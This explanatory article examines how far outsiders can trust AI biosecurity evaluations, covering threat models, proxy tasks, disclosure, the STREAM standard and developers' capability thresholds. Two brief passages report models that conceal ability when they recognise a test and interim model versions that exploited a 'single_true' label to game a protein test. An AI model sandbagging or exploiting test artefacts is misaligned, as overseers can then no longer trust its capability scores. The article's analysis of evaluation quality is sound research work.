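# How far outsiders can trust AI biosecurity evaluations: secrecy, proxy tasks and construct validity

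## What biosecurity evaluations of AI test

A biosecurity evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could help someone cause harm with a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. The companies that build the leading language models run these evaluations before release and publish part of what they find in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be released until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

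These tests use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper substitutes for dangerous ones such as making a weapon, so they do not measure the harm itself. A proxy task might be a written question or laboratory work with a harmless organism. How much an outsider can learn from a system card depends largely on how closely the proxy tasks match the dangerous ones, and outsiders often cannot see the proxy tasks.

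### Two threat models

A threat model is an account of who might do the harm and what that person still lacks. Most developers work with two.

In the novice threat model, someone with little training wants to make a pathogen that science already knows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, labels this level CB-1 and describes it as meaningfully helping a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI calls it "novice uplift". Uplift means how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives little uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models would reach the High level, but Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company was not necessarily predicting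 new types of weapon.

The expert threat model covers new types of weapon, and developers describe it slightly differently. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's version as "expert enhancement", in which the model helps a specialist do more, and do it more easily. Anthropic's CB-2 level concerns a model that can substitute for rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. In that case, the threat is a well-funded team without the specialist. The difference affects the choice of test, because a trial that gives the model to world-class virologists would provide little evidence about a competent team that has none.

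Many people fall between the two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and builds many of the tests in use, guesses in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first offenders are most likely to be people who could almost have managed without AI and who get a little extra help from it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides making and using a biological weapon into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. A test may cover only one of them, so a score means little unless readers know which stage and what kind of person the testers had in mind.

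### Kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from written question sets, also called benchmarks. Some are multiple-choice exams in virology or molecular biology. Others test tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down. For one such test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced realistic mistakes, described the resulting failure and asked what had gone wrong. Testers usually compare the model's score with a human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same test. For several tests, OpenAI also sets an indicative threshold, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers then need a harder one.

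Some evaluations give computer tasks to AI agents, which are models that run software and carry out many steps without a person guiding each one. An agent may have to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it, or interpret raw experimental data, as in the 100 routine tasks of OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. In a prediction task, OpenAI gave its models about half of an unpublished set of measurements on variants of a well-studied human protein and scored their predictions for the rest. The protein is harmless, but OpenAI treats the task as a proxy for design skills that could be used in medicine or to cause harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a more ambitious example from November 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless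 organisms, in an imaginary facility with advanced equipment, and recover from mistakes along the way.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow a hunch, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow, but their findings are the hardest to publish. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for sensitive, non-public information about threats, using short, open-ended prompts. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because they were an information hazard, meaning true information that creates a risk if it becomes known. Readers were given the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", but cannot check it.

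Uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups. In an *in silico* trial, participants work at a computer to answer questions or write a plan, and graders mark the result. In a wet-lab trial, participants must get an experiment to work themselves in a laboratory for handling cells, microbes and chemicals, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. SecureBio regards wet-lab trials as the most convincing evidence short of an actual attack. But they are slow, and a large enough trial costs millions of dollars, while a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to build and a fraction of that to run on each new model. SecureBio considers only one trial so far, by the research group Active Site, to be large enough.

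Refusal tests measure safeguards, but they often appear in the same reports as ability tests, and readers can easily mistake them for ability tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% for OpenAI's model on high-risk biological prompts. That rate helps show what an ordinary user could get from the model, but it reveals little about what the model can do. To measure ability, developers therefore prepare a variant without refusals or filters, which some reports call "railfree" or "helpful-only". The choice of variant can change a result completely. On one hazardous task in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

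### From a score to a risk

Construct validity is how far a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written driving test, for example, has high construct validity as a measure of knowing the rules of the road, but much less as a measure of safe driving, which also takes skills such as steering and judging distances. The evaluations here are meant to measure AI's ability to help cause biological harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes construct validity in this field as often unestablished, because accuracy on written or computer tasks may not predict success in a wet lab from start to finish.

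A low score can help to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even when a high score cannot show that it has one, because a model without the basic knowledge a task requires is unlikely to be able to do it. SecureBio defends benchmarks partly on this ground, but with the condition that a low score is only as informative as the elicitation behind it. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The condition matters because a mistaken all-clear could end in a catastrophe, whereas a false alarm delays a company and annoys some biologists.

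A reader who goes from a score to a statement about danger has to accept three inferences.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. The score is too high if the answers leaked into the training data or if the model picks up patterns in how the questions are written. It is too low if the evaluators fail to draw out everything the model can do, or if the model recognises the test and conceals its ability. SecureBio considers this last problem unsolved.

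Uplift depends on the person using the model as well as on the model's ability. A model may be able to answer a question that a novice would never think to ask. The novice may not notice a wrong answer or may follow a right one clumsily, and some of the help may also be available through a web search. The review cites a 4.16-fold gain for novices with AI help on computer tasks, but advises interpreting it with the limits of benchmarks in mind. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal test, draws a similar lesson from the uplift studies it surveys. It describes a gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and capability in a real laboratory, along with signs of some uplift on individual subtasks.

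Uplift in a trial does not by itself establish real-world risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, what skills they already have, whether the released model would refuse them, and what other obstacles they face. Risk also may not rise smoothly with scores. SecureBio compares biology with coding agents, whose use took off suddenly once they were good enough for many real programming jobs, and doubts that anyone can say in advance where such a point lies in biology. Even a real attack might not settle whether AI had increased the risk, since investigators would have to show that the attack would not have happened without AI.

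Doubts about each inference compound. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the first inference, and 80% confident in each of the two later ones if the one before it holds. Confidence in the whole chain is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The model might be dangerous even if one of the inferences fails, but the score would not then establish that it is.

### Who produces the evidence

Developers produce most of what the public sees, by testing their own models and writing their own system cards. Nonprofit evaluators also contribute. SecureBio, for example, tests some models before release and publishes its own reports, and the developer may also summarise its findings in the system card. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in model cards or risk policies. Five companies' reports therefore rely to some extent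 on one small organisation's questions, and a flaw in those questions would affect all of them.

Government institutes also test models, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published a report. Academic groups and research organisations such as RAND and Active Site also run studies, which mostly appear as preprints (papers posted before peer review).

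### Where matters stand in late 2026

Leading models now outscore experts on most written tests. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question sets. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of a difficult virology test correctly, excluding refusals, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. But on one OpenAI test about laboratory procedures, September's GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% after an adjustment for refusals, while the expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. The same model also fell short of the indicative threshold on all four computer tasks that OpenAI now uses to look for Critical biological ability.

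OpenAI and Anthropic both apply stronger biological safeguards to their leading models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports a High biological and chemical rating for both of OpenAI's November models. Anthropic treats several Claude models as having CB-1 capabilities, and wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Such a rating can be a precaution. OpenAI first applied the High rating to ChatGPT Agent because it saw a risk that the model could meaningfully help novices, which requires less evidence than showing that novices had succeeded.

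Developers have moved on from the novice threshold to the expert one, for which the evidence is newer and more limited. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty, about the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says it is difficult to set an indicative threshold for three of its four Critical tasks, and it has not yet set one for the simulated laboratory.

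### Questions to put to a report

System cards seldom settle these matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, says that reports often give third parties too little information to judge an evaluation's quality. A reviewer can work through the following questions in order.

1. What does the developer disclose about each test, what does it withhold, and is hazard a good enough reason for the gap?
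2. Which capability threshold did the developer apply, and what result would have counted as crossing it?
3. What do the questions and computer tasks measure, and could a model score well on them some other way?
4. Who were the people behind the human baseline, how many took part, and did they work under conditions comparable to the model's?
5. How hard did the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, and which variant did they test?
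6. In trials of people working at a computer, what resources did the comparison group have, and what did the graders mark?
7. In wet-lab trials, what did participants attempt, and how large an effect could the trial have missed?
8. Who ran the tests, with what access, and who controlled what came out?
9. Which of the developer's conclusions can an outsider accept on the answers to the other eight?

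## Checking what a report discloses and what it withholds

System cards usually name each test and give the model's score, but they include few of the questions. Developers have two sound reasons to withhold them. A question or its answer may be an information hazard, and a published question may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer it from memory (contamination). These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy, so it helps to distinguish them when reading a card.

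### What has to stay secret

Hazard covers content that could help an attacker, such as detailed instructions for a critical step in making a weapon, or little-known facts about a particular pathogen. A developer may have to withhold this content indefinitely, because it is just as dangerous after the test is retired.

OpenAI's threat scenarios show how strong the case for secrecy can be. To test its safeguards, the company developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and used them to build a framework that follows an attack through all its stages. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it doesn't publish the scenarios because they may be information hazards, but that it did show them to "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation. A realistic scenario would show an attacker which steps specialists consider hardest and how someone might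 get past them. Removing the pathogen's name might not help much, since a knowledgeable reader could work it out from the rest. Details that are harmless individually can also add up to a plan, and OpenAI couldn't take the scenarios back once people had copied them.

Contamination inflates a model's test score when the model has seen some of the answers in training. Suppose a model would get half the questions right without help, but has seen the answers to a fifth of them. If it gets all of those right, its score rises from 50% to 60% (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), and nobody can detect the leak from the score alone. Developers guard against this by using material that isn't online. For one test, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions that have never been published. GPT-6.2's card describes another, Bio-Probe, in a passage that Turner quotes. The model has to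 estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks its estimates against 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. If those academics publish their results, there will be nothing left to keep secret, but the test will also lose much of its value.

The risk of contamination justifies withholding most of the questions and the answer key while a test is in use, but the developer can still publish one example. In a set of 33 questions, one leaked answer can raise the score by at most three percentage points, and the developer can prevent this by not scoring the published question. Once the test is retired, the developer can release all of it if the content is harmless.

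Readers can tell the two reasons apart by asking what the developer would still have to withhold if nobody ever trained another model. That material is a hazard. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of questions, the answer format, the qualifications of the people who wrote and graded the test, or the score that would have worried the developer. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, tells evaluators to routinely document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

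Evaluators of AI often leave out details of how they ran a test, even when the test has nothing to do with biology. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of published test results for AI models in general, 78% of results lack at least one relevant detail of the test's set-up. The most common omissions are the output length and the decoding settings, which govern how a model picks each word. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the database, warns that the results in the database probably differ systematically from those that nobody has added, so the 78% isn't an estimate for all AI tests, let alone biological ones. Still, it suggests that some of the gaps in biosecurity reporting are due to ordinary poor documentation rather than caution.

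### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard, gives readers a checklist for these gaps. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, apply to chemistry and biology benchmarks. It was revised after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat model each test addresses; results that would rule the ability in or out; an example question and answer |
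| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested; safeguards switched on; methods used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
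| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what to compare the model with instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; near-term predictions; time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. STREAM provides a sample answer for every criterion, and a few sentences are enough for many of them.

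Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing points if the report states that they shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party attests to them. Merely mentioning that outsiders were shown something doesn't meet this condition. For example, a developer might not want to publish the methods it used to get around its own model's safeguards, but an institute could examine them and confirm publicly that the attempt was thorough. Readers would then rely on the institute for that one point and could judge the rest of the evaluation themselves.

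STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. It also counts only what is in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears in the benchmark's original paper gets no credit if the developer leaves it out of the report. The first version covers only benchmarks. STREAM says that many of its criteria will probably carry over to red-teaming and uplift trials, but that they aren't sufficient there.

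### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The companies had no chance to follow it because they published the cards before it came out.

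For most tests, two of the researchers separately compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, though only one did this first check for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases, and sent their findings to the companies for objections. For each criterion, they then took the best rating that any test in any card had achieved.

By that measure, at least one card fully satisfied eight of 23 criteria, and cards satisfied another eight only partly. No card met the other seven. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to one another, such as those for human and automated grading.) Even a card that combined the best reporting from all three companies would therefore score 8 + 8 × 0.5 = 12 points out of 23, or about 52%.

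The real cards scored lower. o3's card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied for one test of laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

The seven unmet criteria include example questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out examples because publishing them could be hazardous or contaminate the test, and elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors. Those worries are reasonable, but a company can publish redacted questions, as OpenAI had already done in a 2024 study, and show its elicitation methods to an outside reviewer.

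Leaving out the falsification conditions is much harder to excuse. A developer could write, without disclosing any biology, that it would have given the model a higher risk rating if the model had beaten human experts on three of five tests. Some companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together without a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only for an example set of results that would have signalled a higher risk.

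Leaving out a harmless number can change how readers interpret a card. Gemini's card compared the model only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which gave the model an advantage in that comparison. Still, readers of the original card could not have learned from it that Gemini was near expert level. In OpenAI's card for o3, o3 tied with the older o1 on a virology test, perhaps only because OpenAI had used an easier scoring format than the one the test's makers later recommended.

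Three cards are a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose companies that published a lot. Other companies disclosed too little for the exercise to be worthwhile. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Cards from 2026

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, partly supports that impression. In 2025, Reed and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and could share them more publicly. The 2026 card gives an indicative threshold for each of the eight biological tests OpenAI still uses. It also gives the number of questions for the four tests of novice uplift, and the number of experts behind the human baseline for three of those four.

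The gaps that Reed and colleagues found remain, though. The biology section has no example question. It lists the tools available for some tasks, but its general description of elicitation is that OpenAI "tested a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It also gives no rule for how many thresholds a model must cross before OpenAI changes its rating. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, an informal review of an earlier OpenAI card, complains more generally that OpenAI leaves out many things that Anthropic includes.

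The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, shows how much a developer can disclose about its methods without revealing anything hazardous. It includes the conditions for the knowledge questions, which Beam had one turn each to answer, with no tools or worked examples. It also includes the name of the software framework that ran the model as an agent on computer tasks. Finally, it describes a formatting fix. On three tests, the answer instructions included a dollar sign that could end up in the model's reply and confuse the scoring program, so the developers removed it before scoring. Without that fix, a capable model could have scored poorly for reasons unrelated to biology.

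Disclosure like this also helps readers find weaknesses. The developers rate Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". The report describes the set-up, so readers can see that the knowledge scores come from single attempts without tools, and can ask whether a more determined user would get more out of the model.

### A private test of 33 questions

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". The model's card describes them as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that this description doesn't show whether the questions ask for facts or for planning, whether they have one clear answer or several acceptable ones, or whether a general summary would earn full marks or none.

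Even without seeing the questions, a reader can use the number of them to estimate how precise a score is. If a model answers 23 of the 33 correctly, it scores 70%. Assuming the questions are like a random sample of all those the test could have included, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates compatible with the result, runs from about 53% to 83%. The same percentage on the 322-question virology test in the GPT-6 Astra card would give an interval of about 65% to 75%. A ten-point gap between two models on the 33-question set is a difference of about three questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

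The reader can't tell whether the test is relevant. A high score would be fairly unremarkable if the questions tested facts found in any textbook, but much more worrying if they required the model to plan around obstacles. A low score would be reassuring on an easy test but might mean little on a very hard one. An outsider could use the results to compare Anthropic's models with each other, provided the company ran the test the same way each time and the differences were large. The results would be a poor basis for any statement about how dangerous a model is.

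Anthropic has good reason to keep these questions private, given their subject. But it could have published one heavily redacted example, or reported how many questions were about facts and how many were about planning, without helping an attacker.

### Two experts looking for novel threats

Redaction works less well for the novel-threat exercise in the GPT-6.2 card, in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive ideas out of the model. If the developer blacks out the name of the virus in a question about a failed experiment, readers can still see how hard the problem is. But removing the dangerous part of an idea may leave nothing, so OpenAI's case for withholding the specific findings is convincing.

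A reader can reasonably conclude from the passage Turner quotes that two experts tested a railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, one without its usual restraints, and weren't impressed. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the model's poor performance. Besides the general verdict of "weakness", the experts reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

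Readers can conclude little about expert attackers, however, because OpenAI chose short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is just starting to look for dangerous ideas. OpenAI's Critical threshold largely concerns a model that helps an expert develop a novel threat. A real expert would bring their own ideas, reject weak answers and push the model to improve them. Outsiders can see this mismatch in the public description, without access to the secret findings.

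The description also omits basic numbers, such as how many prompts the experts tried and how long they spent. The number of prompts would matter even if they had seen no worrying ideas, which is a stronger result than the one they reported. With none in 30 independent prompts, the true rate of worrying ideas could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With none in 300, the upper limit would fall to about 1%. Even at 1%, someone who asked 200 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one such idea. That figure overstates the danger from a layperson, who would also have to recognise the one good idea among roughly 200.

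OpenAI could publish these numbers without revealing any biology. It could also report whether the two experts agreed, and whether they had tried the same prompts on an older model or compared the answers with what a person could find online. Readers have only two sentences that OpenAI selected from the experts' internal report. Since OpenAI says that nobody shared details beyond the testing group, it seems no independent reviewer could confirm that those sentences are a fair summary. STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming, so these omissions don't break its rules. OpenAI also describes the exercise as a pilot. It's best to treat the verdict as weakly reassuring evidence.

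### Substitutes for publishing the questions

The simplest substitute for publishing a test's questions is to publish one redacted example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommended in March 2025 that reports on benchmarks include one question from the set, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. To get full marks under STREAM, a developer must also state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. Readers need that statement because the developer chooses the example and may pick an impressive one.

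Even an honestly chosen example might not reveal a problem with a test. If a fifth of the questions on a large test have little to do with the threat, one random example has a 20% chance of being such a question, while five random examples have about a 67% chance of including at least one. An outsider could draw the examples at random and let the developer redact them.

Developers could also write harmless parallel questions, which pose the same kind of problem about a safe organism. They could publish all of them, and other researchers could run them on any model. But it is difficult to show that the harmless questions measure the same thing as the hazardous ones. A developer could test this by privately running several models on both sets, then publishing how closely the scores correlate.

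Models may also behave differently when a question sounds dangerous. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 private questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific about the stages of making a biological threat. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. A similar adjustment added only four points on OpenAI's test of commonly published laboratory procedures. The two tests differ in other ways, but a set of harmless questions would probably not have revealed most of this effect.

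Developers can also publish statistics about the questions, such as how many deal with each stage of an attack, how hard experts find them, and how often graders disagreed. These help readers judge whether the test is precise and carefully made. They can't show that the test is relevant, because a well-made test of the wrong skill would also have excellent statistics. Developers may also need to withhold some results, since a detailed breakdown of the hazardous topics on which a model does best could show attackers where to start.

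For hazardous material, the most informative substitute for publication is secure access, in which outside reviewers read the full questions and transcripts under strict confidentiality and publish their judgement. They can find faults that readers of a system card can't. OpenAI's staff found one such fault by reading transcripts from a protein test that the company has since retired. Each problem had one correct answer among five candidate proteins, and the test was meant to hide the number of correct answers from the model. Some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw, but an outsider with only the scores would not have suspected it.

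Some access of this kind already exists. SecureBio's pre-release tests, for instance, follow principles that build on AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. But an outside reviewer's word is only useful if the public knows what the reviewer examined and concluded. OpenAI says that trusted third parties saw its three threat scenarios, but its account of them doesn't name those parties or report what they thought. A signed statement that the scenarios were realistic and covered the main dangers would be far more helpful, and it could be made without revealing any scenario.

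Reviewers may also not get to test the version the public will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed this, so the public had to rely on the company's word. The same thing could happen with biological safeguards. Before giving weight to an outside endorsement, a reader should check which version of the model or safeguards the reviewers had, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

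## Checking the threshold

Once readers know what a developer has disclosed, they can next look for the result that would have changed the developer's verdict. A rating such as "High" involves a good deal of judgement, both before and after testing, even though it sounds like a measurement.

### From a sentence to a score

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it helps novices enough that they can create a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI starts by guessing what stops novices today. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it guesses that one of the main obstacles is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI then picks tests of those skills and sets an indicative threshold for each test.

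The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming and wet-lab studies. The company's top management can reject the group's advice. The decision also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no score determines it automatically.

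A reader can disagree with any of these steps. For example, if the real obstacle for novices were obtaining materials, a model could exceed every threshold without making an attack much more likely.

### The thresholds in 2026

The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic define their novice and expert thresholds.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
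| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production of a regulated or new one without human intervention | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
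| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and using a new weapon, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

The last column matters because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model can therefore count as High even if it adds nothing to what rival chatbots already offer. If a trial's comparison group uses today's internet, which is full of AI-written answers, the trial could find little uplift from a model that is well above OpenAI's threshold.

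The wording also leaves out how many novices have to succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or to all of them. Anthropic's phrase for CB-1, "significantly help", doesn't specify a proportion either.

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and repeats the definitions almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3. The framework's examples make the boundary between Tier 1, the lowest level, and Tier 2 unclear, though the tests are supposed to find it. Troubleshooting common failures is an example of Tier 1, while help that leads to "accurate and successful troubleshooting" is an example of Tier 2. All four of OpenAI's tests for High involve troubleshooting,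 so a good score could fit Tier 1 or Tier 2.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company still promises to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters on the model's answers, access controls and security measures.

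In May, Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regards the new version as a clarification. The new wording could still change a verdict, because a model that only made such a team much faster would seem to meet the old description, whereas the new one requires the model to substitute for a specialist the team lacks. Only weeks after this change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, so readers who compare that judgement with earlier ones need to know which wording applied to each.

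The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no test scores. The company says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers for strong arguments instead. This avoids false precision, but readers have to find out from each system card what would have counted as a bad result.

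Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" on its tests, which a model is meant to reach before the critical level so that the company has time to prepare.

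### How GPT-5.6 did against its bars

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, the largest being Sol. OpenAI rated all three High in biology, but not Critical. The table gives the best score that OpenAI highlights for the family on each test. This is Sol's score except on the tacit-knowledge test, where the smaller Terra did best.

| Test | Score | Bar | Origin of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For High** | | | |
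| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% | 80th percentile of experts |
| Published laboratory procedures | 43.5% | 54% | 80th percentile of experts |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 84.1% | 80% | Experts' most common answers |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.0% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts |
| **For Critical** | | | |
| Ranking variants of a virus shell | 0.529 | 0.600 | Guidance from experts |
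| Protein binding | 7.6% | 30% | Survey of 20 experts, plus OpenAI's specialists |
| DNA design | 13.7% | 90% | Survey of 20 experts, plus OpenAI's specialists |

Scores were above the bar on three of the four tests for High and on none of the three for Critical. The bars for High come from the scores of people who took the tests, while those for Critical come from people's opinions about what score would be worrying.

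### Moving the bars for High

An expert at the 80th percentile does better than about four in five of the experts tested, and OpenAI's samples were small. The policy does not set that level as the minimum a model needs to help a novice, and an average scientist could probably teach a beginner a lot.

OpenAI's choice of threshold hardly matters for virology. SecureBio wrote the questions and reports that Sol outscored every human expert on each of its knowledge tests. The model would have passed even if OpenAI had set the threshold at the best expert's score.

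Sol failed only the test on published procedures, and the choice of threshold determines that result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the median expert's score on the same test as 42%. Against that threshold, Sol's 43.5% would have passed by less than two questions out of 108. The 2025 card also calls the 54% the "consensus" expert score, while the 2026 card calls it the 80th percentile. These are different quantities, though they could happen to be equal, and OpenAI doesn't explain the change of label.

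On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI used a stricter threshold. It took the experts' most common answer to each question and scored those answers as if they came from one person. A consensus like this usually scores higher than most members of the group, because individual mistakes cancel out. The consensus scored 80%, while the expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%. Terra passed the 80% threshold by about two and a half questions out of 60, and only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Refusals would have mattered much less with a threshold of 63%. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score in September was also 63%, which matches the 80th-percentile expert but is far below the consensus.

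Using the 80th percentile throughout would therefore leave the count at three out of four, and using the median would raise it to four. The High verdict barely depends on where OpenAI set these thresholds, and much more on whether the tests measure what novices lack.

OpenAI also warned that two of the three passes, on tacit knowledge and on unpublished procedures, came from tests that may be saturated. The new models scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both, which OpenAI attributed to saturation and noise. Saturation is plausible for the test on which models score 84%, but less so for the one on which the best score is 48%. The questions that models still get wrong may be flawed or unreasonably hard, or the models may have stopped improving at this skill, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

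A model that scores above a test's threshold has still passed, even if the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes between models. But retiring saturated tests could distort later counts of passes. In September, OpenAI said it was considering retiring both tests. If it had done so before testing GPT-5.6, the same model would have passed one test out of two instead of three out of four.

### Moving the bars for Critical

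The virus-shell test comes from gene-therapy research. The model has to rank variants of the shell by how well they package their contents. Its score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if its order matches the laboratory's exactly and 0 if there is no relationship. A simple, freely available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI calls its threshold of 0.600 preliminary and says it is based on guidance from internal and external experts.

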